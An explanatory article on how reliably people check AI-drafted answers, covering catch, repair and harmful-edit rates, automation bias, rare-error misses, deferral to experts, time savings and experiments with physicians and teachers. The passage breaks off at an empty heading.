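# Human checking of AI-drafted answers: how reliable it is and whom it convinces

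## What a draft-and-check pipeline is

In a draft-and-check pipeline, an AI model writes an answer and a person, called the checker, approves, edits, rates or rejects it before anyone uses it. The checker may be an expert, a paid rater or a volunteer. Clinics use such pipelines for replies to patients, social media platforms use them for fact-checks, and AI developers use them to produce data for testing and training their models. The pipeline combines the model's speed with the checker's judgment and keeps someone answerable for the result. Having a checker does not guarantee that the answers are more accurate, or that readers are right to trust an answer more because a person reviewed it.

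### One question from draft to record

Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and how tall it is, and the model drafts the answer that it opened in 1889 and is 324 metres tall. The checker splits this into claims that can be true or false separately, here the date and the height. For each claim, the checker searches for a source, finds the relevant passage and uses it to reach a verdict. The date is correct, but the height is outdated. Many web pages give 324 metres, which was right until a new antenna raised the tower to 330 metres in 2022. A checker who stops at the first page that agrees with the draft will approve the wrong height.

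*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) describes a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind that works through the same steps: claims, search, quotations, reasoning, then a rating. The study's human raters chose between "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Doesn't require attribution", and could also answer "Can't confidently assess". These options are sensible, since a claim without evidence may still be true. For scoring, though, the researchers counted the middle options as "Inaccurate" and treated "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

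The checker can approve the draft, edit it (for example, changing 324 to 330), reject it, or escalate it to someone who knows more. The system then stores the question, the draft, the verdict and any correction. Developers can use that record to measure the model or train the next one, so an error the checker approves can skew the measurements or carry over into the next model.

### Where the person comes in

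In the most laborious version, the checker edits every answer. Data companies work this way when a model suggests labels for thousands of documents and annotators correct them. In a less laborious version, the checker only approves or vetoes each draft. The checker then has to recognize that a draft isn't good enough, but doesn't have to know the right answer. The drawback is that a veto leaves the reader without an answer until someone writes a replacement.

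A third version has several people judge each draft and takes the majority view. Jain and colleagues paid online raters to judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, from about five or six ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. Voting cancels out mistakes that people make independently, but it does much less about mistakes they share. For example, five raters who all rely on the same outdated page about the Eiffel Tower will agree with one another. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when all of them have seen the same machine suggestion.

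People can also decide only the doubtful cases. This approach, called routing, hybridization or deferral, either keeps the model's answer or sends the question to a person. If the model is 95% confident of the tower's date and 55% confident of its height, only the height goes to a person. Routing needs calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers given at 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. When routing works, it can produce complementarity, where people and the model together are more accurate than either alone. In the Gemini experiment, the fact-checking model alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, and using the human majority's answer for the seventh of sentences where the model was least confident raised the total to 89.3%.

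Finally, people may judge answers that no reader is waiting for, so that their verdicts can be used in later training. Checking can also start before there is a draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI writing tools that show the user a plan of their steps before writing. Reviewing the plan should reveal a misunderstood request early, but the AI generates the plan too, and the researchers warn that people may accept a coherent plan as uncritically as they accept a finished text.

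### Why a mostly truthful model still needs checking

A model that is right 97 times in 100 still produces three wrong answers, usually in the same fluent prose as the rest, so its average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh compares AI to a fast and polished intern whose good and bad work sound equally confident. She says parts of an answer may be wrong, missing or out of date.

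These faults need different kinds of search. A checker can usually catch an invented fact, such as a court ruling that never happened, by looking for it and finding nothing. An outdated fact is harder to catch because it has real sources. An omission is harder still because the draft contains nothing to look up. For example, an answer about visiting the Eiffel Tower might give the correct opening hours but leave out that the summit can close in high winds. A checker who verifies each claim in that answer will find them all true.

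A writer can stop once the question is answered, but checking has no natural end. As Feigh points out, the checker cannot tell beforehand whether the draft contains a mistake, what kind it might be, or which sentence it is in, and so has to choose when to stop looking. She compares this to airport screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same is true of text, a better model makes checking harder in one respect, because errors become rarer and each remaining one is easier to miss.

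Checkers can disagree even about whether something is an error. *skLEP* (2025) is a test set for Slovak language models, built partly by machine translation. One native speaker marked 30 translations as needing correction, but other annotators judged 16 of them fine as they were.

The draft also makes keeping the existing text the easy option. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing alongside an AI, said, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." People working from a draft need a reason to take a sentence out rather than a reason to put one in. Correcting errors also takes effort. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, and those who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong suggestions. The researchers planted the suggestions themselves,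 so the result concerns how people behave, not how good any particular model was.

### Correcting machine translation

Long before chatbots, translators were post-editing, which means revising a machine translation until its quality is acceptable. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of post-edited translations, instructs linguists to compare the source with the machine's suggestion and look for typical faults, such as word order carried over from the source language. The finished text should read as if someone had written it in the target language.

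Researchers in this field learned to score the edits as well as the final text, and three of their measures apply to any draft-and-check pipeline. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the checker notices are wrong. The repair rate is the share of noticed errors that the checker then corrects properly. A checker who sees that 324 metres is wrong and changes it to 320 has caught the error but not repaired it. The harmful edit rate is the share of correct drafts that the checker makes wrong, for instance by changing 1889 to 1887, the year construction began. These three rates and the model's error rate determine how accurate the final answers are.

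Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, provide the counts for a worked example that counts individual errors instead of whole drafts. They used three commercial systems (DeepL, eTranslation and Systran) to translate English abstracts of research papers on language technology into French, then had two groups correct the translations.

| Post-editors | Errors noticed | Catch rate | Repaired properly | Repair rate | Correct passages spoiled |
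|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 285 of 353 | 81% | 255 | 89% | 33 |
| Translators and linguists | 227 of 358 | 63% | 194 | 85% | 26 |

The two groups were about equally good at repairing errors but differed in how well they noticed them, which suggests that subject knowledge matters most for detection. This finding needs some caution, because the translators' group had only four people and the experts were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers, whose meaning they were unlikely to misunderstand. Both groups also introduced errors into correct text. Such errors can be simple typing mistakes. In *skLEP*, a post-editor made one translation worse by typing the same word twice.

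Post-editing research has two more lessons for checkers of factual answers. First, corrected text tends to keep the machine's phrasing, which *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) calls "post-editese". By analogy, an answer can keep the model's framing and choice of material even after a thorough fact-check. Second, assistance may not save the checker time. Assistance here means anything shown to the checker to help judge a draft, such as sources, explanations, critiques or alternative answers. *QE4PE* (2025) tested highlights on the words most likely to be wrong. The highlights sped up translators working into Italian but made little difference for those working into Dutch. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had worked with highlights were slower with them than without, some taking up to twice as long. The session without highlights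 came last, so practice may explain part of that gap.

### Splitting the work: Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent passages to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to be shortened or proofread. Here people wrote the drafts, and the workers who edited them were the unreliable part. The researchers' rule of thumb was that about 30% of open-ended work came back poor. Some workers fixed one typo and stopped, others did far too much, and a few introduced new errors. In an essay on *Of Mice and Men*, one worker cut the title to *Of Mice*, and another edit called the novel a movie.

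Find-Fix-Verify gives each part of the job to different people. In the Find stage, workers only mark passages that need attention, and the system keeps those that at least a fifth of the workers marked. In the Fix stage, three to five workers rewrite a marked passage and can't change anything else. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, and nobody may vote on their own. Separating Find from Fix matters because a lazy worker who does both will pick the easiest error and ignore the rest.

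The proofreading version caught 33 (67%) of the 49 errors in five texts and fixed 29 of those 33 (88%). All four failed repairs were in passages with another error, where workers had fixed only the more noticeable one. Nearly half of the individual corrections that workers proposed were ungrammatical, but the vote still usually chose a good one. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that people are much better at verifying than at authoring.

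This is weaker evidence against the view that checking is hard than it seems, because the voters had an unusually easy task. Someone else had already found the suspect passage, and the voters only had to compare a few rewrites of it. A person checking a whole AI-written answer also has to find the suspect passages. Even so, the voters made many mistakes. When the researchers examined Soylent's text-shortening feature, they found that voters had removed 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites, but also 15 sound ones.

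### Watching automation

A third body of research began with control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for failures, a task people do badly. Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that people can keep effective visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also fade while the machine does the work, so operators may need the most training on the systems that fail least.

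A person checking a drafted answer is better placed than an operator watching dials, because the draft doesn't change and the checker can take a break. But Bainbridge also called the monitor's task impossible because, if a company installs a computer where human judgment is inadequate, a human has no clear basis for deciding which of its outputs to accept. That problem applies fully to checking answers.

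A checker can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting a model's wrong output when the checker would have done better unaided. For example, a checker who would otherwise have looked up the tower's height lets 324 metres pass because the model wrote it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output, as when the checker deletes the correct date out of general suspicion. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's output is correct and to look less hard for evidence against it.

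Skitka measured this with 80 students on a simulated flight task. The work appeared in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and in a 1999 journal article. The students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

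Too much trust in the aid does not explain this very well, because the students relied on it even though they underestimated it. They thought it caught about 81% of events, but it caught 94%. Removing the aid would not have helped overall, since the students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events and the others to 83.68. The aid prevented many ordinary mistakes but introduced a smaller number of a new kind, in the places where a human check was supposed to matter.

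Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and found that both experts and novices showed automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. The pattern has appeared again with current AI. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports an experiment with 416 people in which an AI assistant left checkers' overall accuracy almost unchanged while their catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

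## Theory: when checking makes answers more accurate and saves time

The effect of checking on the accuracy of a model's answers depends on how many errors the model makes, what share of them the checker catches, and how many correct answers the checker changes to wrong ones. Checking can therefore improve the answers even when the catch rate is low, or make them worse even when it is high.

### Repairs against spoiled answers

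An answer can leave the pipeline correct in two ways. Either the model was right and the checker left the answer right, or the model was wrong and the checker noticed and repaired the error. Let a be the model's accuracy, h the harmful edit rate, c the catch rate and r the repair rate. Then:

final accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)·c·r

Suppose a checker notices half of all wrong drafts (c = 0.5), repairs 80% of those (r = 0.8) and spoils 2% of correct drafts (h = 0.02). If the model is 90% accurate, 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The checker repairs 40 of them and spoils 18 of the 900 correct ones, so accuracy rises to 92.2%. If the model is 99% accurate, only 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. The same checker repairs 4 of them and spoils about 20 of the 990 correct ones, so accuracy falls to 97.4%.

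Checking pays when the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, when (1 − a)·c·r is greater than a·h. Rearranged, this gives the break-even condition:

h < c·r·(1 − a)/a

| Model accuracy | Accuracy after this checker | Harmful edit rate at which checking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.4% | 10% |
| 90% | 92.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 95.1% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.04% |

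This checker stops helping once the model is about 95.2% accurate. Better models still produce better final answers, but final accuracy rises by less than the model's accuracy does. With a 99% accurate model, even a checker who catches and repairs every error must spoil fewer than about 1 in 100 correct drafts to improve accuracy. As models improve, it matters more that checkers leave correct text alone, and an instruction to "be more critical" can lower accuracy if it raises h along with c.

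The calculation changes if the checker can only approve or veto drafts, because a mistaken veto doesn't give readers a false answer. However accurate the model is, the published answers are more accurate than the drafts whenever the checker vetoes a larger share of wrong drafts than of correct ones. Suppose the checker vetoes half of the wrong drafts and 2% of the correct ones from the 99% accurate model. The published answers are then 99.5% correct, and about 25 questions in 1,000 go unanswered. Where a missing answer does little harm, allowing only a veto is safer than letting the checker edit freely.

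### Rare errors are easier to miss

The table assumes that checkers catch 50% of errors in every row. That rate is probably too high for the bottom rows if checkers, like the airport inspectors in Feigh's comparison, miss a larger share of what they rarely see.

The evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the best-known experiment in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This setting is closer to checking a draft than the control-room studies were, because the image in a screening task stays in view until the expert decides to move on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 2016).

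Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, an article on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. The rarity of each kind of target matters too. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a checker who is good at spotting wrong dates may still miss an invented quotation if one appears only once a month.

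Wolfe's figures give a rough illustration of the break-even condition. With a 99% accurate model and a repair rate of 80%, a checker who misses 7% of errors breaks even at a harmful edit rate of 0.75%. If the checker misses 30% because errors are rare, the break-even rate drops to 0.57%.

Researchers disagree about why this happens, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people adapt to rare targets by responding too quickly. Participants who could correct their last response caught many of their own mistakes. If responding too quickly were the only cause, an undo button would fix most of the problem.

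Later work has been less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. A false alarm can lead a checker to make a harmful edit to a draft, so this remedy could raise both c and h. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reported more success with scattered test items whose answers the researchers knew, followed by feedback. But the benefit depended on how often the probes contained the same kind of target, so planting wrong dates among the drafts might do little to help checkers catch invented quotations.

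The explanation remains open. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people with targets in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to drifting attention. If they are right, letting checkers undo their last answer won't help much, because they never noticed the error. None of these experiments used written answers. The effect may well be smaller in text, because a checker can split a text into claims and look each one up, which nobody can do with a mammogram.

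### The most that a person and a model can gain together

So far the checker has edited the model's answer. We can also have the person and the model answer separately and ask how good the best combination of the two could be.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities for this. The opportunity is the share of questions on which the person is right and the model wrong. The risk is the share on which the person is wrong and the model right. Suppose 100 questions come out like this:

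| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 8 (opportunity) |
| Person wrong | 15 (risk) | 7 |

The model alone gets 85 right and the person alone gets 78. An oracle, an imaginary chooser who picks the right answer whenever either party has it, gets 70 + 8 + 15 = 93. That is 8 more than the model (the opportunity) and 15 more than the person (the risk).

The oracle's accuracy always exceeds the model's by the opportunity and the person's by the risk. Its gain over the more accurate of the two is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. In the example, that gain is 8 points, which is the most that any method of choosing between these two sets of answers can achieve.

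The opportunity can never be larger than the model's error rate, so with a 99% accurate model even a perfect chooser gains at most one percentage point. Replacing all the model's answers with the person's gains the opportunity but also takes on the whole risk, which in the example means a loss of 7 points. The checker in the accuracy formula faces the same trade-off, with (1 − a)·c·r corresponding to the opportunity and a·h to the risk. It is better to take the person's answer only where it is likely to help.

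### Choosing which answers go to a person

The simplest form of routing is selective prediction, which uses only a threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose the 99% accurate model's 100 least confident drafts out of 1,000 contain 8 of its 10 errors. If the checker with the 2% harmful edit rate edits only those 100, the checker repairs about three errors and spoils about two correct drafts. Accuracy rises to 99.1%, whereas editing all 1,000 would lower it to 97.4%. Errors also make up 8% of the drafts checked instead of 1%, which should make them somewhat easier to notice. However, nobody checks the drafts that contain the other two errors.

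All of this depends on whether low confidence identifies the errors. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. A model that reports 99% confidence on every answer and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check.

Selective prediction also ignores how accurate the person is. Suppose the model refers questions to a person whenever it is less than 80% confident. If it is 55% confident of the Eiffel Tower's height, it refers the question even when the available checker gets such heights right only half the time, which makes the final answer slightly less likely to be right. If it is 90% confident of when a village museum opened, it answers the question itself, even when a local volunteer would be right 98% of the time.

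*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer, which takes the person's ability into account by including the human expert's decisions in the loss that training tries to reduce. In the simplest version, each wrong final answer adds one point to the loss, whether it came from the person or the model. The best rule is then to defer exactly when the person is more likely than the model to answer that question correctly. A model trained this way can be weak on questions the person handles well, and training can concentrate on the rest.

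Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from samples of the expert's past decisions. The system combines a classifier that answers with a "rejector" that decides whether to pass the question on. Standard training works through small improvements, but a count of mistakes changes only in whole numbers, so training can't minimize it directly. They replaced the count with a smooth substitute that extends cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. They proved the substitute consistent, meaning that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule.

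The guarantee is weaker in practice because real models come from a limited family. Later researchers extended the method to a choice among several experts. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), losses of this kind do not guarantee finding a perfect rule, even when the family of models being trained contains one. Another problem is that the rejector learns from the expert's past performance, and an expert who now receives only hard questions, and more of them, may perform differently.

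### Why the errors should differ

Even a good chooser can improve on the model's accuracy only where the person is right and the model is wrong. If a person and a model are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the person is right on 90% of the model's mistakes. The opportunity is then 9 points, and an oracle that always picked the right answer when either had it would reach 99%. The opportunity is zero if they make exactly the same mistakes, because the person then adds nothing.

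Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out the cases in between for image classification. In their model, the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label, and the true label tends to score higher. Write s for the strength of that tendency relative to the noise, with s_H for the person and s_M for the machine, and ρ for the correlation between their scores once the truth is accounted for. When the noise is equally large for both, the strength of the best statistical combination is:

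combined strength² = (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ·s_H·s_M) / (1 − ρ²)

For two equally skilled partners, this simplifies to 2s²/(1 + ρ), so the squared strength doubles if their errors are independent and does not change if they are perfectly correlated.

Steyvers and colleagues tested when a person paired with a machine beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines, using 145 participants, five image-recognition networks and 4,800 distorted pictures. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with around 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two machines. This lower correlation let mixed pairs win, but only if the partners were about equally accurate. With the correlations the researchers used for their theoretical prediction (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for machines), the formula favours the mixed pair only while s_M is between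 about 0.8 and 1.4 times s_H. Even with completely uncorrelated scores, a mixed pair could win only if the partners' accuracy did not differ too much.

The formula also covers the easier goal of beating the better partner alone. Adding a person to a stronger machine raises the squared strength by (s_H − ρ·s_M)²/(1 − ρ²). This gain is zero when s_H equals ρ·s_M, so a person adds nothing if their signal is 40% as strong as the machine's at a correlation of 0.4, or 80% as strong at a correlation of 0.8. A weaker checker can still help if they make mistakes in different places from the machine.

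These results are for image classifiers from 2022 and earlier. A statistical rule combined the classifiers' answers with people's, weighing the confidence of both. The participants answered without having seen the machine's answer, unlike someone who edits a draft.

### When checking saves time

Many organizations adopt these pipelines for speed, and speed has a break-even point of its own. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, give a simple version. GDPval is OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's work with that of a human professional, without knowing which is which. For the time estimate, the researchers assume that a professional has the model draft the work, reviews the draft, and does the whole task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough:

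expected time = drafting + review + (1 − w) × doing it oneself

Here w is the chance that the draft is good enough. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves, and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced a draft in little more than a minute, and graders preferred it to the professional's work 12.5% of the time. The expected time is 1 + 109 + 0.875 × 404, or about 464 minutes, so using the model adds about an hour to the professional's work. GPT-5, from 2025, took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its draft 39% of the time. The expected time falls to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes and makes the work 1.12 times as fast.

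The pipeline saves time when w is greater than the time for drafting and review divided by the time it takes to do the task oneself. With these figures the threshold is about 28%, nearly all of it due to review. Asking the model to try again doesn't change the threshold, but it increases the time saved above it and the time lost below it. With unlimited retries, GPT-5's speedup grows to 1.39 and GPT-4o's falls to 0.46, less than half the speed of working alone.

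Newer models are well past the threshold. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a score of 84.9% for that model, counting ties as well as wins. On the same looser count, the best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. If a tie is good enough to use, and drafting and review take as long as they did with GPT-5, the expected time drops to about 175 minutes, a speedup of 2.3. More recent launches don't allow the same calculation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports an Elo rating, a relative score like those used in chess, on a variant of the test, and the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has no GDPval figure.

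Review time limits the speedup, however good the drafts are. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) points out that if someone reviews every draft for 109 minutes, even a flawless model with GPT-5's drafting time makes the work at most 3.56 times as fast. OpenAI's announced figure, that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, excludes review time. The formula also underestimates the speedup in one respect, because it assumes the professional starts over after every failed draft, when many drafts need only a small repair. Lijo therefore puts GPT-5's true speedup between 1.12 and 3.56.

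The formula also assumes that the reviewer never approves a bad draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their estimate, which leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. Lijo suggests putting time and errors on one scale by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. The result is the most time that each extra error can waste before the time saving disappears.

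He applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those given the model and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without it. Using the model therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 0.245 errors, which breaks even if each error takes 47 minutes to discover and correct. If errors take longer than that, as most wrong answers to a client surely do, the consultants would have done better without the model.

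### Effort and independence

The accuracy formula uses the same catch rate for the checker whatever the model, and the GDPval formula uses the same review time. Real checkers adjust their effort to what they expect to find, and checking every model's answers equally hard would be wasteful.

Suppose, in Lijo's model, that an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clean up if it gets through. A checker who wants to minimize total time should spend about 12 minutes on each draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, and will catch 92% of the errors. When only 1% are wrong, the same checker should spend less than a minute on each draft and will catch 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of answers go out with an error. Under these assumptions, a more accurate AI makes the work faster but leaves the final answers no more accurate, until its error rate drops below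 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. The final error rate stays exactly constant because of how Lijo models the search, but people who expect fewer errors would also check less under other modeling choices.

Checking becomes less reliable when the checker underestimates the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 40 financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave 3%, the reviewer looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The experiment involved no people, but a human checker who has heard that a model is "almost always right" has the same reason to check less.

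The other assumption is that the person's judgment doesn't depend on the draft. Researchers usually calculate opportunity and risk from the answers of people working alone, then use them to estimate what checkers could add. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues that Illingworth reported, AI assistance lowered the catch rate, and assisted people's errors overlapped more with the model's. In the terms of Steyvers and colleagues, seeing the model's suggestions raises ρ. Opportunity measured with people working alone therefore probably overstates what the same people would correct when shown the draft.

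## Controlled experiments: how often people catch errors in AI drafts

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which drafts are wrong, and organizations that use AI drafts rarely know this. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training young doctors to work with AI note-taking, points out that studies of these tools in clinics have measured time and workload, but not whether clinicians catch errors. Experimenters know which drafts are wrong because they plant the errors themselves or ask questions whose answers they already know. Their experiments are somewhat less realistic than everyday use, since they decide how common errors are and a missed error harms nobody.

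### Errors that get past the checker

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 invented patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

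In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI drafts. Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians per faulty draft must have edited it but left the error in. A record showing that someone edited a draft is therefore poor evidence that they checked it. The researchers counted an error as missed if it was still in the reply when the physician sent it, so a physician who noticed the wrong drug name but left it in counts as having missed it.

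All 20 physicians worked from drafts, and no comparison group wrote its own replies. The study therefore measures how reliably the physicians checked the drafts, but it can't show whether the drafts made their replies worse, because some might have overlooked the blood clot anyway.

Results are similar for other kinds of work. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that scores videos of teaching. The researchers planted wrong scores among the correct ones, and experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the scores that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. By the accuracy formula, these experts would spoil more scores than they fixed if the AI were more than about 81% accurate, assuming that every objection led to a change and every change to a wrong score corrected it.

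The experts objected more often than they revised their own ratings. They made revisions in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% of cases where it was right. Not revising was probably sensible sometimes, because the expert's own rating was already correct.

People can also miss an error while looking at the evidence for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective in hidden ways. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, which could not expose the defect. Others found evidence of it but misread it.

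Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. A misheard word often makes no sense in context, and such frequent errors probably keep reviewers alert. The same article warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, and the error involving the child's ketoacidosis was an omission.

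### Worse than no AI at all?

Whether a faulty draft does harm depends on what the checker would have done without it. A 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, comes close to testing this. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

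Physicians with the faulty advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with faulty advice still got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. They did better than the participants in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, although diagnosis is a different task from editing a letter.

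The trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice, because the comparison group received error-free advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below the level the professionals reached without AI advice.

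*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) also compared people with and without AI, and it always let them decline to answer, an option that most experiments leave out. That option is relevant to checking because a checker who can't judge a draft should escalate it, which requires admitting ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some of them could also see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

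In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time and people with access to it 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the conditions without money at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Because AI access reduced the number of correct answers, some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

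The researchers designed the questions so that the AI would fail, though newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of them correctly. The experiments therefore show how people react to a confident wrong answer, but not how often they would meet one. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right and stopping would often be reasonable.

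### Does the AI label matter?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people respond differently to a bad suggestion when they think it comes from AI rather than a person. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They had chosen the grade themselves, but told half of the teachers that it came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI system. In one version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, the student had one answer right and deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. A checklist marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could find the fair grade by counting the correct ones.

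When the harsh suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' final grades were on average about 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points when it was labelled as an AI's. Adjusted for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the label was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap with the colleague label. With the lenient suggestion, the label made no significant difference.

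The label effect is small compared with how far teachers' grades were from the fair grade under either label. The suggested grade was three points off, and the average teacher's grade was still off by about half that or more, even with the checklist in front of them. Some of this gap may come from teachers grading more subjectively than the checklist implies, which the study can't rule out because no group graded the exercise without a suggestion. Still, much of what looks like trust in AI here may be reluctance to overturn a grade someone else has already given.

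Goulas and colleagues attribute the label effect mainly to perceived ability, arguing that teachers left harsh grades unchanged when they thought the AI was competent. This explanation is weak because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and gave those ratings after they had graded the exercise.

### When physicians edit a good draft

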